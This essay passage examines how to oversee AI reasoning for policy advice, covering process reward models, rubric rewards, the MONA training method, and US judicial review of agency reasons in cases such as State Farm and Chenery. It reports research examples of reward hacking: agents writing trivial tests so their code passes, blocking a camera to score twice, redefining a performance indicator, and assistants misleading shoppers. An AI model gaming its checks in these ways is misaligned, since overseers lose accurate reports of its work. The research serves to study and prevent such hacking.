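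This design suits policy better than step labels do. The verifier doesn't need a definition of a step or a reference answer, and because it evaluates the whole argument, it could detect that the 10% and the 2 billion describe different floods. One model could list objections to a flood analysis and another could check whether each objection was real. But the training began with scores from mathematicians, who mostly agree on whether a proof is valid, whereas economists and flood engineers would agree much less about a flood analysis.

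### Rubrics as rewards

For tasks without checkable answers, developers increasingly base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria like those in *MoReBench*. Liu and colleagues describe rubrics written by people, another model or the reward model itself.

A rubric lets people see the standard and argue about it. A council could publish a page of criteria for flood advice and hear objections before the adviser makes any recommendations. This is much easier than inspecting the internal workings of a process reward model.

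But rubrics can leave out something important. Suppose the criteria give three points for the source of the flood estimate, two for naming who pays and none for comparing cheaper options. A system trained on them loses no points by ignoring the embankments. It may also learn to mention sources in whatever way earns points from the model doing the marking. Liu and colleagues cite recent findings that models can exploit incomplete rubrics and marking errors, so that a higher rubric score need not mean a better answer.

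### Right answers by wrong methods

Training models on answers has made them much better at getting answers right, but their reasoning does not always justify the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) use the term "solution hacking" for reaching the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing or trying out candidates, without a valid derivation. They flagged shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among answers that ordinary marking counted as correct, they flagged between 8.2% and 44.1%, depending on the model.

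A panel of AI models flagged the shortcuts. It missed 39% of those that human experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

Some of these shortcuts are harmless, though, to a city that wants sound advice. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and found them. The study counts this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the primes.

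The worrying cases are those where a model proposes an answer, checks that it fits some of the conditions and never rules out the alternatives. Such a solution can pass a step-by-step check because each step may be valid. A flood adviser could likewise start with the barrier, show correctly that it is worth 200 million and costs 100 million, and never compare it with the other options. A reviewer would have to check whether the argument as a whole supports the barrier over those options, because checking each step separately would not show this.

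Telling models not to take shortcuts and letting them decline to answer helped somewhat. Under the strictest instructions, three leading models declined 22.5% of hard problems and got 33.3% right, down from 41.5%. The share of answers that were both right and free of flagged shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had relied on shortcuts. A government might likewise want an adviser that can say it has no sound basis for a recommendation.

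### What carries over to policy

If a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and a proof that passes is valid. A program can also check parts of a policy analysis, but an analysis that passes those checks may still be bad.

| Part of the analysis | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Every calculation | Whether these are the right sums to do |
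| Citations | Whether the source exists and contains the figure | Whether the source is reliable and fits this river |
| Consistency | Whether depths, dates and prices match throughout | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |
| Forecasts | Short-term ones, against later events | Whether past floods are a guide to future ones |
| Options | Whether the analysis covers a standard list | Options that are not on the list |
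| Competing interests | How the advice changes with different weights | Which weights are right |

The checks on arithmetic, citations and consistency are easy to run and would catch real errors. They could also catch the mismatch between the three-metre and four-metre floods if the system had to state the depth behind each figure. For competing interests, a program can show the council that the barrier stops being worthwhile if, say, houses are counted equally instead of by price, but the council still has to choose how to count them.

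It is unclear whether a process reward model could learn to judge the rest. None of these experiments tested one on policy analysis, and Liu and colleagues report that reward models often do worse in unfamiliar domains, so success in mathematics is weak evidence. Training one would require labels from people who know the subject, and the usual ways of cleaning such labels would cause problems because they screen out disagreement. Uesato and colleagues dropped raters who often disagreed with others, along with problems that raters found ambiguous, which removed about 20% of their data. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. This filtering removes mistakes in arithmetic, but in policy it could remove the people who think the city should protect the poor district first.

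A more modest use of step scores is to choose which analyses a person reads. Uesato and colleagues found that when a model could decline the 30% of problems where its reward model was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. A city could similarly send low-scoring analyses to its engineers. This would work for doubtful figures and muddled arguments, which a scorer has some chance of recognising. But an analysis that left out the embankments and got everything else right would probably score well, and so would not be sent to the engineers.

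## Rewarding actions for how they look in advance

Scoring the steps of an argument works on finished reasoning. An AI system that acts over weeks or months, for instance by setting up a programme and then running it, poses a further problem, because its early actions can change how people measure its later ones. One proposed answer is foresight approval, a reward based on how useful an overseer expects an action to be, given before anyone has seen its results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind combined foresight approval with a limit on how far ahead rewards count in training. They called the method *MONA*, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or short-sighted training with far-sighted approval.

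### How an early step pays off later

Suppose a city asks an AI agent to speed up repairs in public housing. The agent first defines an on-time repair, and a reviewer scores the definition from 0 to 1. The agent can measure repair time from when a tenant reports a fault or from when an inspector confirms it, which may be three weeks later. The reviewer finds the later start a bit odd but defensible. The agent then schedules the repair crews, and its second score is the share of repairs that count as on time under its definition.

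| When the clock starts | Reviewer's score | Share on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's report | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Inspector's confirmation | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.75 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning increases the total reward, so it teaches the agent to redefine the indicator and then meet it, even though no tenant gets a faster repair. The reviewer gave the worse definition a lower score at the first step, but the agent lost only 0.10 there and gained 0.35 later. To deter the agent, she would have had to score that definition below 0.55, which she would be unlikely to do unless she already saw what it was for.

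Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking, where getting the high score requires at least two of the steps. They argue that feedback on each step does not prevent it if training also credits early steps with later rewards. The agent then learns a process that looks good and scores well at the end. A process reward model has the same weakness if developers train an agent to maximise the sum of the model's scores.

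### The two objectives

MONA can use exactly the same feedback as ordinary training. The difference lies in which rewards count towards which action.

| Training | What the action at step i should maximise |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over j from i+1 to T |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

Here sᵢ is the situation at step i, aᵢ is the action the agent takes, r is the reward for that action, and T is the last step. E means the average over the ways things might go, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops the sum over later steps. It keeps the immediate reward, rᴵ, and adds the approval, rᴬ, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

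In the housing example, the reviewer's score for the definition serves as the approval. Under MONA, the agent learns to start the clock at the tenant's report because that definition scores 0.90 and the alternative scores 0.80. It then schedules the crews as well as it can and gets 0.60. Its total of 1.50 is lower than the 1.75 of the agent that moved the clock, so a city that chose between them by score would wrongly pick the agent that moved the clock.

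By the paper's main theorem, an agent under ordinary training that is choosing an action has an incentive to control every situation and reward from that step to the end of the task. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if its action can affect, through that thing, a reward that counts in its objective. MONA removes later rewards from the objective, so the arrows leading to them no longer create incentives.

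The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, not everything an agent might do. In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say there are no guarantees. Each step toward a hack might happen to look best to the overseer. Or the agent might have picked up goals that differ from its reward, and take a single action that commits its later self to them.

### Writing easy tests and blocking a camera

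The first experiment closely resembles the housing example. An AI agent built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another AI model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. The agent then wrote the program, and its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, which came with separate tests that the agent never saw. Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind of training ten times.

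After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was gaming the tests. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program passed all ten by returning the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It scored lower in training than the other agent but higher on the hidden tests.

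Part of this success came from the grader. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, pointed out that a trivial test is still a correct test, and asked Lindner, a co-author of the paper, why MONA did not reward it as highly as a thorough one. Lindner thought the AI grader probably favoured more thorough tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not tried a grader that scored correctness alone. If the housing reviewer gave both definitions 0.85, MONA would likewise not push the agent towards either one, and the outcome would depend on what the agent tended to write before training. So the overseer has to rate the honest option at least slightly higher, even if she does not understand the hack.

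The experiment was also somewhat artificial. Gemini could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance. Lindner told Filan that nobody would build a coding agent this way, and that the project had hoped to produce realistic demonstrations but hadn't.

The second experiment used a game on a four-by-four grid, with at most 50 moves. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points per move. The designers wanted it to push in one box. The game ended when a camera detected a box going into the hole, but the agent could block the camera's view with a box and then score twice. The approval came from a program that already played as intended and estimated how good each position was for a player like itself.

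In DeepMind's released data, the agent given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also trained the habit out of an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, which suggests that it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many moves ahead the agent was trained to look. Agents that looked further ahead blocked the camera more often. When random errors were added to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to play well, so developers with a poor overseer must choose between an incompetent agent and a riskier one. When the trick required more boxes, and therefore more moves, the agent could safely be trained to look further ahead. But a developer outside a toy game would not know how many moves the trick takes.

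### Approval that depends on results

Showing the overseer what happens next, to improve her guesses, can bring the hacking back. In a third experiment, on loan decisions, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judgment about the agent's first step. They had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the agent learned to write its first step so that it steered the fixed copy towards decisions that scored well.

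Approval therefore has to depend on how good an action seems. The paper ranks ways of producing that approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer forms her score | In the housing example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task herself | Asks whether she could speed up repairs with this definition | Rejects plans she could not carry out |
| Judges the action, assuming the agent carries on | Asks whether the definition looks useful for the work ahead | Misses benefits she cannot see |
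| Asks a stronger predictor | Has a prediction market forecast the on-time rate | The forecast may rise only because the definition changed |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulator | Schedules simulated crews and counts | She may complete the hack without noticing |
| Has the agent finish it in a simulator | Counts the agent's simulated repairs | Most hacks return |
| Waits for the real result | Measures the rate after a year | Same as ordinary training |

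The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right in many cases. The prediction market is the row that should worry governments, since they often rely on models that forecast an indicator but give little explanation of why it moves. Filan and Lindner concluded that approval goes wrong when an overseer correctly predicts the high on-time rate but doesn't see that it comes from the later clock. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high rate has no reason to approve of the later clock, and one who foresees it and understands its source will disapprove. Lindner thought a person thinking a plan through would rarely predict the rate without seeing its source, but agreed that a market could.

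Delegation can also cause this problem. If the agent proposes a contractor whose pay depends on the on-time rate, the overseer can be fairly confident that the rate will rise without knowing how. Filan described a similar case in which an agent sets up a company or a program to pursue a target on its behalf. Lindner replied that approving such a step rewards the outcome in advance, and that the team had no general answer to the problem.

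Some recent research is moving towards using results. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents a training method that assigns credit to individual steps using information that becomes available after the task ends. Because this method gives an agent feedback on every step, it could easily be mistaken for process supervision, but MONA rules out this kind of feedback.

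### Persuading the overseer

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming experiment, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the answer to each test separately. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs, which was easy because the trick was visible in the code. Persuasion is harder to penalise. The housing agent could attach a memo arguing that inspectors' dates are more reliable than tenants'. If the memo raised the reviewer's score for the later start from 0.80 to 0.95, MONA would teach the agent to choose the later start. Farquhar and colleagues allow agents to explain their actions before the overseer scores them, but acknowledge that this makes single-step hacking more likely.

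The size of a step matters for the same reason. If the city treated the whole repair programme as one step and scored it at the end, moving the clock and then meeting the target would be a single-step hack. Lindner advises using the longest step within which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan people couldn't recover from. For a public body, this would mean approving the definition, the budget and the schedule separately, and probably freezing the definition before the agent sees the second task.

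Experimental evidence shows that approval in advance can reward an AI for raising false hopes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required resolution. During training, an AI model gave the ratings. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

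| | Ratings before the outcome | Ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once people knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned what they had bought. This evidence is directly relevant to MONA because the usual training of chatbots on human ratings, which Lindner calls "kind of MONA already", also rewards one response at a time.

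Farquhar and colleagues reply that exaggerating to a customer is a single-step hack, which developers should fight by other means, such as giving overseers better tools. They think showing overseers the outcome would be more dangerous with very capable systems, because it would bring back the incentive to prepare a hack over several steps.

Both sides may be right about their own cases. A shopping assistant can't change a television's resolution, so a simulated outcome exposes its lies. But the housing agent wrote the definition that the simulation would use, so a simulated outcome would show 95% of repairs on time and make the reviewer more confident in a bad choice. Simulated outcomes look safe only where the agent can't influence how they are measured. The shoppers also couldn't check what the assistant told them, whereas a policy reviewer can look up how long inspections take, though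 not what effects a reform will have in 2045.

### When the overseer is imperfect

In the camera experiment, MONA's overseer already knew how to play. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced it with one that had to learn. Heath trained two simple statistical models on examples from the game, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to a hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

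The agent with the best of these learned overseers never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer.

In these very small pilot runs, Heath trained agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, and ran most settings only once. The 11.9% comes from a run of 1,536 steps, so the agent behind the 99.9% had roughly 650 times as much training. The gap could be due to the weaker overseer or to the shorter training. The absence of hacking is hardly reassuring because, as Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. With longer training, Heath's agent might have learned to do the task or to block the camera.

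There is good evidence that MONA transfers an excellent overseer's judgment to the model being trained, but almost none about how it performs with an overseer that a government could train. Nobody has a program that already makes the right decisions about flood barriers or housing, and a city that had one could use it directly instead of training another model with MONA.

### Good ideas that look wrong

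An agent that learns only from approval will also miss good strategies that its overseer cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder at first but later considered it brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult, perhaps impossible, to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance.

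Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates how much performance is lost. Lee did not laugh at the move, and the commentators found it strange but not foolish. Other moves by Go programs did look bad at first, but people could often see the point after playing them forward about ten moves. Lindner adds that judging an idea is easier than having it, and that he often approves of research proposals he would not have thought of. This has some mathematical support. If the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, the agent that MONA produces will do at least as well as the expert, and may do better. Filan suggested testing how much better by training a Go program on the judgment of a good amateur.

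Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how good the unfamiliar plans are. If a good plan gains the city 50 million and a bad one loses it 20 million, rejecting every plan the overseer can't follow costs the city money on average only when more than two in seven of those plans, about 29%, are good. In Go that share was high because the rules define winning perfectly, so a strange plan that won was a good plan. An agent trained on the on-time rate would produce both good and bad strange plans, and the overseer couldn't tell from the reward which were good.

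For slow decisions, the loss is smaller than the Go example suggests. AlphaGo could discover unusual moves because it learned from the results of a great many games, and no flood adviser will ever have that many floods to learn from. Most of the loss is in decisions with quick and reliable results, where a city has less need for MONA.

For example, closing a road can sometimes shorten everyone's journey, because drivers who each pick the fastest route may get in each other's way. An overseer who had never heard of this effect would give the closure a low rating, and an agent trained on her approval would learn to stop suggesting closures. An agent trained on measured journey times instead could learn the effect in a few weeks. The overseer could still approve a two-week trial on one street because she expected to learn something from it, and use the measurements when she judged the next proposal.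 MONA permits this because the trial's results are by then part of the agent's situation, but she must not go back and reward the trial according to how it turned out.

A subtler problem is that the agent learns the overseer's habits. A housing department that has always dealt with delays by hiring more inspectors will tend to approve of proposals to hire more. Over many rounds of training, its AI adviser would learn to propose what the department already does, with better arguments. Using several overseers with different backgrounds might help, but then someone has to decide how much weight to give each overseer's scores.

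### Is it worth the cost yet?

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems because they thought developers could still notice and correct reward hacking, and the stakes were low. Hacking has since become easy to find in long programming tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of roughly 70% to 84% for three models on one benchmark, and an average of 44% on another. The gap between measured and real performance also widened as the agents took more steps. MONA would help only with hacks that take several steps to set up, but the case for trying it on realistic tasks is now stronger.

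Caleb Biddulph, who worked on MONA, has since explored a less demanding option that keeps the outcome reward. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) left the model unchanged and used the reward to improve its written instructions. The resulting instructions described the hacks in plain language. When the researchers deleted those passages, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains. In the housing example, an auditor might find a line telling the agent to start the clock at the inspection, and delete it. But she would have to recognise the line as a hack, and MONA was designed for hacks that she would miss.

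## How courts review an agency's reasons

US judges often have to review decisions by people who know far more about the subject than they do. Caputo quotes Supreme Court Justice John Paul Stevens, who said during the Court's discussion of a technical air pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Arbitrary-and-capricious review gives judges an alternative to deferring to the agency. It comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. An agency usually makes a rule by publishing a proposal, inviting public comments, and publishing the final rule with an explanation. If someone sues, the court compares that explanation with the material the agency had when it made the rule. In 1946, a challenger had to show that no plausible set of facts could support the rule. Today, according to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable*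 (2016), the agency has to show that it had an adequate rationale when it acted. Lawyers call this more demanding standard "hard-look review".

### What a court asks

The Supreme Court gave the standard statement of the test in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), and later cases have added detail. Suppose a federal agency, rather than the city, is deciding whether to pay for the flood barrier.

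| What the court asks | How the agency could fail |
|---|---|
| Did it consider the factors the law makes relevant, and no forbidden ones? | It picks the river that runs through a friendly senator's state |
| Did it ignore an important aspect of the problem? | It never mentions the embankments, though its own engineers proposed raising them |
| Do the facts connect to the choice? | It accepts the 10% risk, then refuses the barrier because a flood is "not a realistic prospect" |
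| Did it answer serious objections? | A hydrologist writes that the records come from the wrong river, and nobody replies |
| Did it explain a change of course? | It approved the barrier last year and now cancels it without saying why |

The agency does not have to discuss every conceivable alternative, and a court will uphold a badly written explanation if it can follow the reasoning. In *Thin Rationality Review*, the law professors Gersen and Vermeule (2016) emphasise that the relevant factors are those in the statute, not those a judge finds important. When they wrote, agencies also had considerable freedom to interpret unclear statutes, and so to decide which factors counted. The Supreme Court ended that in 2024 in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

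### The airbag case

*State Farm* shows how a court applies these questions. The Department of Transportation had required seat belts in new cars since 1967, but too few people wore them. In 1977, it ordered carmakers to install "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the passenger when the door closes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA cancelled the requirement before it took effect.

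NHTSA had a fairly sensible argument. It had expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave that way. NHTSA therefore said it could not count on belt use rising by even 5 percentage points. According to the appeals court, belt use would have to rise by 13 points to justify the cost of about $1 billion.

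The Supreme Court rejected this argument. It reasoned that if people would detach the belts, that was a reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but it did not justify giving up on airbags, which NHTSA still described as effective. NHTSA could have required airbags in every car, but its explanation did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed that this omission was arbitrary.

The justices were more cautious about the evidence on seat belts. In surveys of two car models sold with automatic belts, 70% to 84% of people used them, compared with 31% to 34% for ordinary belts in the same models. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the buyers were unusual and most of the cars would not start with the belt unfastened. Use was still 70% in the 13,000 cars that would start with the belt unfastened, which might be a reason to doubt NHTSA's view. But the Court left it to NHTSA to decide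 how far the surveys applied to other drivers.

Five of the justices objected to a gap in NHTSA's reasoning. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of drivers already wore belts some of the time, and NHTSA's own surveys had found that many people forgot to fasten them. Automatic belts would protect those people by default. NHTSA might have had a reason to discount this benefit, but it had not explained it.

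NHTSA had also rejected belts that could not be detached, saying that people feared being trapped after a crash. In 1978, it had concluded that people could get out of such belts easily, and it did not explain why it changed its mind.

Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought NHTSA had adequately explained its decision on detachable belts. Rehnquist added that a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for weighing costs and benefits differently. The majority sent the decision back to NHTSA for further consideration, without forbidding a change of policy or requiring airbags.

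### Reasons given at the time

At the Supreme Court, the industry's lawyers raised several new arguments against requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. The justices refused to consider these arguments because NHTSA had not made them when it cancelled the rule.

The principle that courts judge an agency's order by the reasons the agency gave in it goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). A utility company's managers had bought about 8% of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. The SEC would not let them convert those shares into stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already laid down, but courts had laid down no such principle. The SEC then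 told the Supreme Court that its own long experience with reorganisations justified the decision. That may well have been a good reason, but the SEC had not given it in the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that basis.

Appeals courts are more lenient with lower courts than with agencies. They will normally uphold a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out that courts also uphold statutes for reasons Congress never stated. The Court treated the SEC differently because Congress had given the policy choice to the SEC, and judges who supplied the missing reason would be making that choice themselves.

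The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. The managers gained nothing from winning their first case, but the SEC had now published its theory of why such purchases were dangerous, which later companies could read and dispute.

The *Chenery* rule controls when an agency gives its reasons, but it doesn't ensure that those are its real reasons. Courts generally assume they are unless there is strong evidence of pretext.

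Courts also may not add procedures to those the law requires. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978), an environmental group complained that it had not been able to cross-examine witnesses or demand documents while the Atomic Energy Commission was making a rule on nuclear fuel. An appeals court found the Commission's procedures inadequate, but the Supreme Court reversed on this ground. Carmakers later cited the ruling in *State Farm*, arguing that making NHTSA consider airbags would also add a procedure. The justices replied that they were not telling NHTSA how to consider airbags, only that it could not drop the rule without considering them. The distinction is real, but an agency that expects a court to check that it answered every serious comment will probably set up a procedure for answering comments.

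### What the court does not judge

A court judges an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time, not on whether the policy was the best choice or whether it worked. In *State Farm*, none of the justices had to decide whether automatic seat belts would save lives, or whether saving them was worth $1 billion. Rehnquist wrote that NHTSA could still cancel the whole requirement if it gave a rational explanation.

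The distinction between process and substance is less clear in extreme cases, because a court can also overturn a decision for a "clear error of judgment", or because it is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion. Caputo describes this as judging plausibility rather than correctness. A judge who finds a policy absurd will probably also spot gaps in the explanation more easily, and it is hard to see how any rule could prevent that.

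British courts look for some of the same faults, such as ignoring a relevant consideration. But under their traditional test of unreasonableness, from a 1948 case about Sunday cinemas in Wednesbury, a decision fails only if no reasonable authority could have made it. That is closer to the American test of 1946 than to *State Farm*. British public bodies also have no general duty to give reasons, although particular statutes and fairness often require them to. The European Union's treaties require legal acts to state the reasons behind them. EU courts treat missing reasons and bad reasons as separate faults, so they can annul a decision for lack of reasons without deciding whether it was right.

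### How strict the test is

The Supreme Court rarely rules against an agency for acting arbitrarily, although law students learn *State Farm* as the leading case, which makes the test sound severe. Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 rulings on such claims from the term that began in 1982 up to the time they wrote. Agencies lost only five on that ground alone, a success rate of 92%, or 88% if one adds three cases that they lost partly on other grounds.

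They think *Baltimore Gas*, which the Court decided in the same term as *State Farm*, is a better guide. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing staff to assume that certain nuclear wastes in permanent storage would have no significant effect on the environment. An appeals court called this arbitrary, but the Supreme Court upheld it because the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where judges should be most deferential. The two cases are easier to reconcile than their reputations suggest, because the Commission had discussed the uncertainty and made a judgment about it, whereas NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags.

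Gersen and Vermeule also defend this leniency, under the name "thin rationality review". An agency has to act for reasons, but in their view these can include reasons to stop investigating. Suppose two designs for the flood barrier seem about equally good, the wrong choice would waste at most 1 million, and a study to tell them apart would cost 3 million. The agency can then rationally flip a coin, even though it can't say why the chosen design is better. They add that experts sometimes know things they cannot easily explain to a judge. An agency would fail their test only if it had no reason, or one with no connection to its task. In *Judulang v. Holder* (2011), for example, immigration officials had made a person's chance of relief from deportation depend on an irrelevant comparison between two parts of a statute.

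The coin-flip argument is convincing. The argument from unspoken expertise is more dangerous, because an agency with no good reason could make it too.

Win rates are also a less reliable measure of courts' strictness than they seem. If courts are strict, agencies will write careful rules and win most of their cases, perhaps about as often as they would win with careless rules before lenient courts. Government lawyers also choose which defeats to take to the Supreme Court, presumably the ones they expect to reverse. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge all this but doubt that it matters much, because David Zaring's review of many studies found that agencies won about 70% of the time whatever standard the court applied. That finding is weak support for their view, because we would also expect a constant win rate if agencies and their opponents adjusted to each standard.

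Appeals courts, which hear far more of these cases, are tougher. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein found that agencies won 64% of 653 cases between 1996 and 2006, although about 85% of those cases came from a single labour agency. The Environmental Protection Agency won nearly 80% of its cases. Individual panels can be very demanding. In *Business Roundtable* (2011), one struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule on shareholder elections partly because the SEC had not decided which of several cost estimates was most plausible. Gersen and Vermeule regard that case as an outlier.

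### Two recent rulings

The Supreme Court has since reviewed agencies' reasons strictly in some cases and leniently in others. *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) concerned a plan to reduce smog that drifts from one state into another. The EPA had worked out which pollution controls were cost-effective across a group of states, but some of those states then dropped out. By five votes to four, the Court put the plan on hold for the challengers while the case continued, because it thought the EPA had probably failed to explain whether the same controls would still be cost-effective for the remaining states. Roll Call's report *Supreme Court blocks EPA's cross-state air pollution plan* (2024) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as saying of any such explanation that "it does not appear in the final rule".

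Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, thought the record contained the explanation. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Supreme Court Pauses the Good Neighbor Plan* recounts that she read the record as showing that the EPA's method arguably did not depend on the number of states. She also argued that nobody had clearly raised the objection during the comment period, and that the majority had not found the plan itself unreasonable. The plan paused over this fault could have prevented up to 1,300 premature deaths in one year, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court blocks EPA smog control plan*.

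A year later, in *Seven County*, the Court told judges to review agencies less strictly. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The law requires a detailed statement of a project's environmental effects, and the federal rail board had produced one of more than 3,600 pages after six public meetings and 1,900 comments. An appeals court threw out the board's approval after finding that it had not properly considered the extra drilling and refining that the railway would lead to. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. Five of them said that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail such a statement needs. They added that even a deficient statement should not stop a project unless there is reason to think that the agency might have rejected the project had the statement been adequate.

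The other three justices had a narrower and arguably better reason. By law, the board could not have rejected the railway because of what happened at oil wells and refineries, so studying them could not have changed its decision. A good test for any process check is whether a missing analysis could have affected the choice. A flood adviser's report, for example, is no worse for leaving out a chapter that the council would have to ignore.

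John Roberts, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. They halted a smog plan over one unanswered point and then warned lower courts not to micromanage a study of 3,600 pages. The cases involved different statutes, and Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) notes that agencies still get deference only within a "zone of reasonableness". But an agency lawyer reading both would have trouble predicting how much explanation is enough. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), criticizes the Court for spending only a few sentences on why the meaning of a "detailed" statement was mostly a matter for the agency, when it could have treated this as a question of law and decided it without any deference.

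### What review achieves

Sending a decision back to an agency sometimes changes the outcome. In *To the Chevron Station*, Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott (1990) followed up cases that courts had returned to agencies and found that the challengers eventually got major changes in about 40% of them. This happened in the airbag case, where the department brought back a passive-restraint requirement in 1984, but not in *Chenery*. In *Ossification Revisited*, William Jordan (2000) looked at rules that the main appeals court for agency cases had sent back between 1985 and 1995, and found that agencies still carried out their policies in about 80% of cases.

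If agencies lose 30% of challenges and make major changes after 40% of those losses, court review leads to major changes in about 12% of challenged decisions. This figure is very rough because the two rates come from different studies and periods. It also leaves out what may be the largest effect of review, that officials write better-supported rules when they expect a judge to read them. None of these studies measured whether the new policies were better than the old ones.

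The main complaint about court review is that it makes rules slow and expensive to produce. In the 1990s, the law professor Thomas McGarity and others argued that fear of the courts was "ossifying" rulemaking, as agencies piled up studies to answer every conceivable objection. In a recent example from Caputo, the EPA took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

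Gersen and Vermeule compare judicial review to a phantom that "can scare, but rarely hurts", and the data do not show that it has paralyzed rulemaking in general. They cite a study that found EPA rules took an average of a year and a half from start to finish, and a broad survey by Jason and Susan Yackee that found agencies issuing large numbers of rules fairly quickly.

But an agency that writes thousands of pages for fear of losing in court may be delayed by a year even if it wins the case. Averages also mix routine updates with the few contested rules that attract lawsuits, and they omit rules that agencies abandoned or never started. McGarity's complaint is probably wrong about the typical rule but may be right about the most important ones.

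### What carries over to AI systems

Most of the questions in the table do not depend on who made the decision. A reviewer can ask whether an AI flood adviser ignored the embankments or reversed last year's advice without explanation, just as a court would ask about an agency. The *Chenery* rule matters even more for AI, because a language model can produce a respectable argument for almost any decision in seconds. A city should therefore store the adviser's reasons before anyone objects, and judge the decision on those reasons. *Vermont Yankee* suggests that reviewers should announce their requirements in advance instead of inventing new ones when they dislike the advice.

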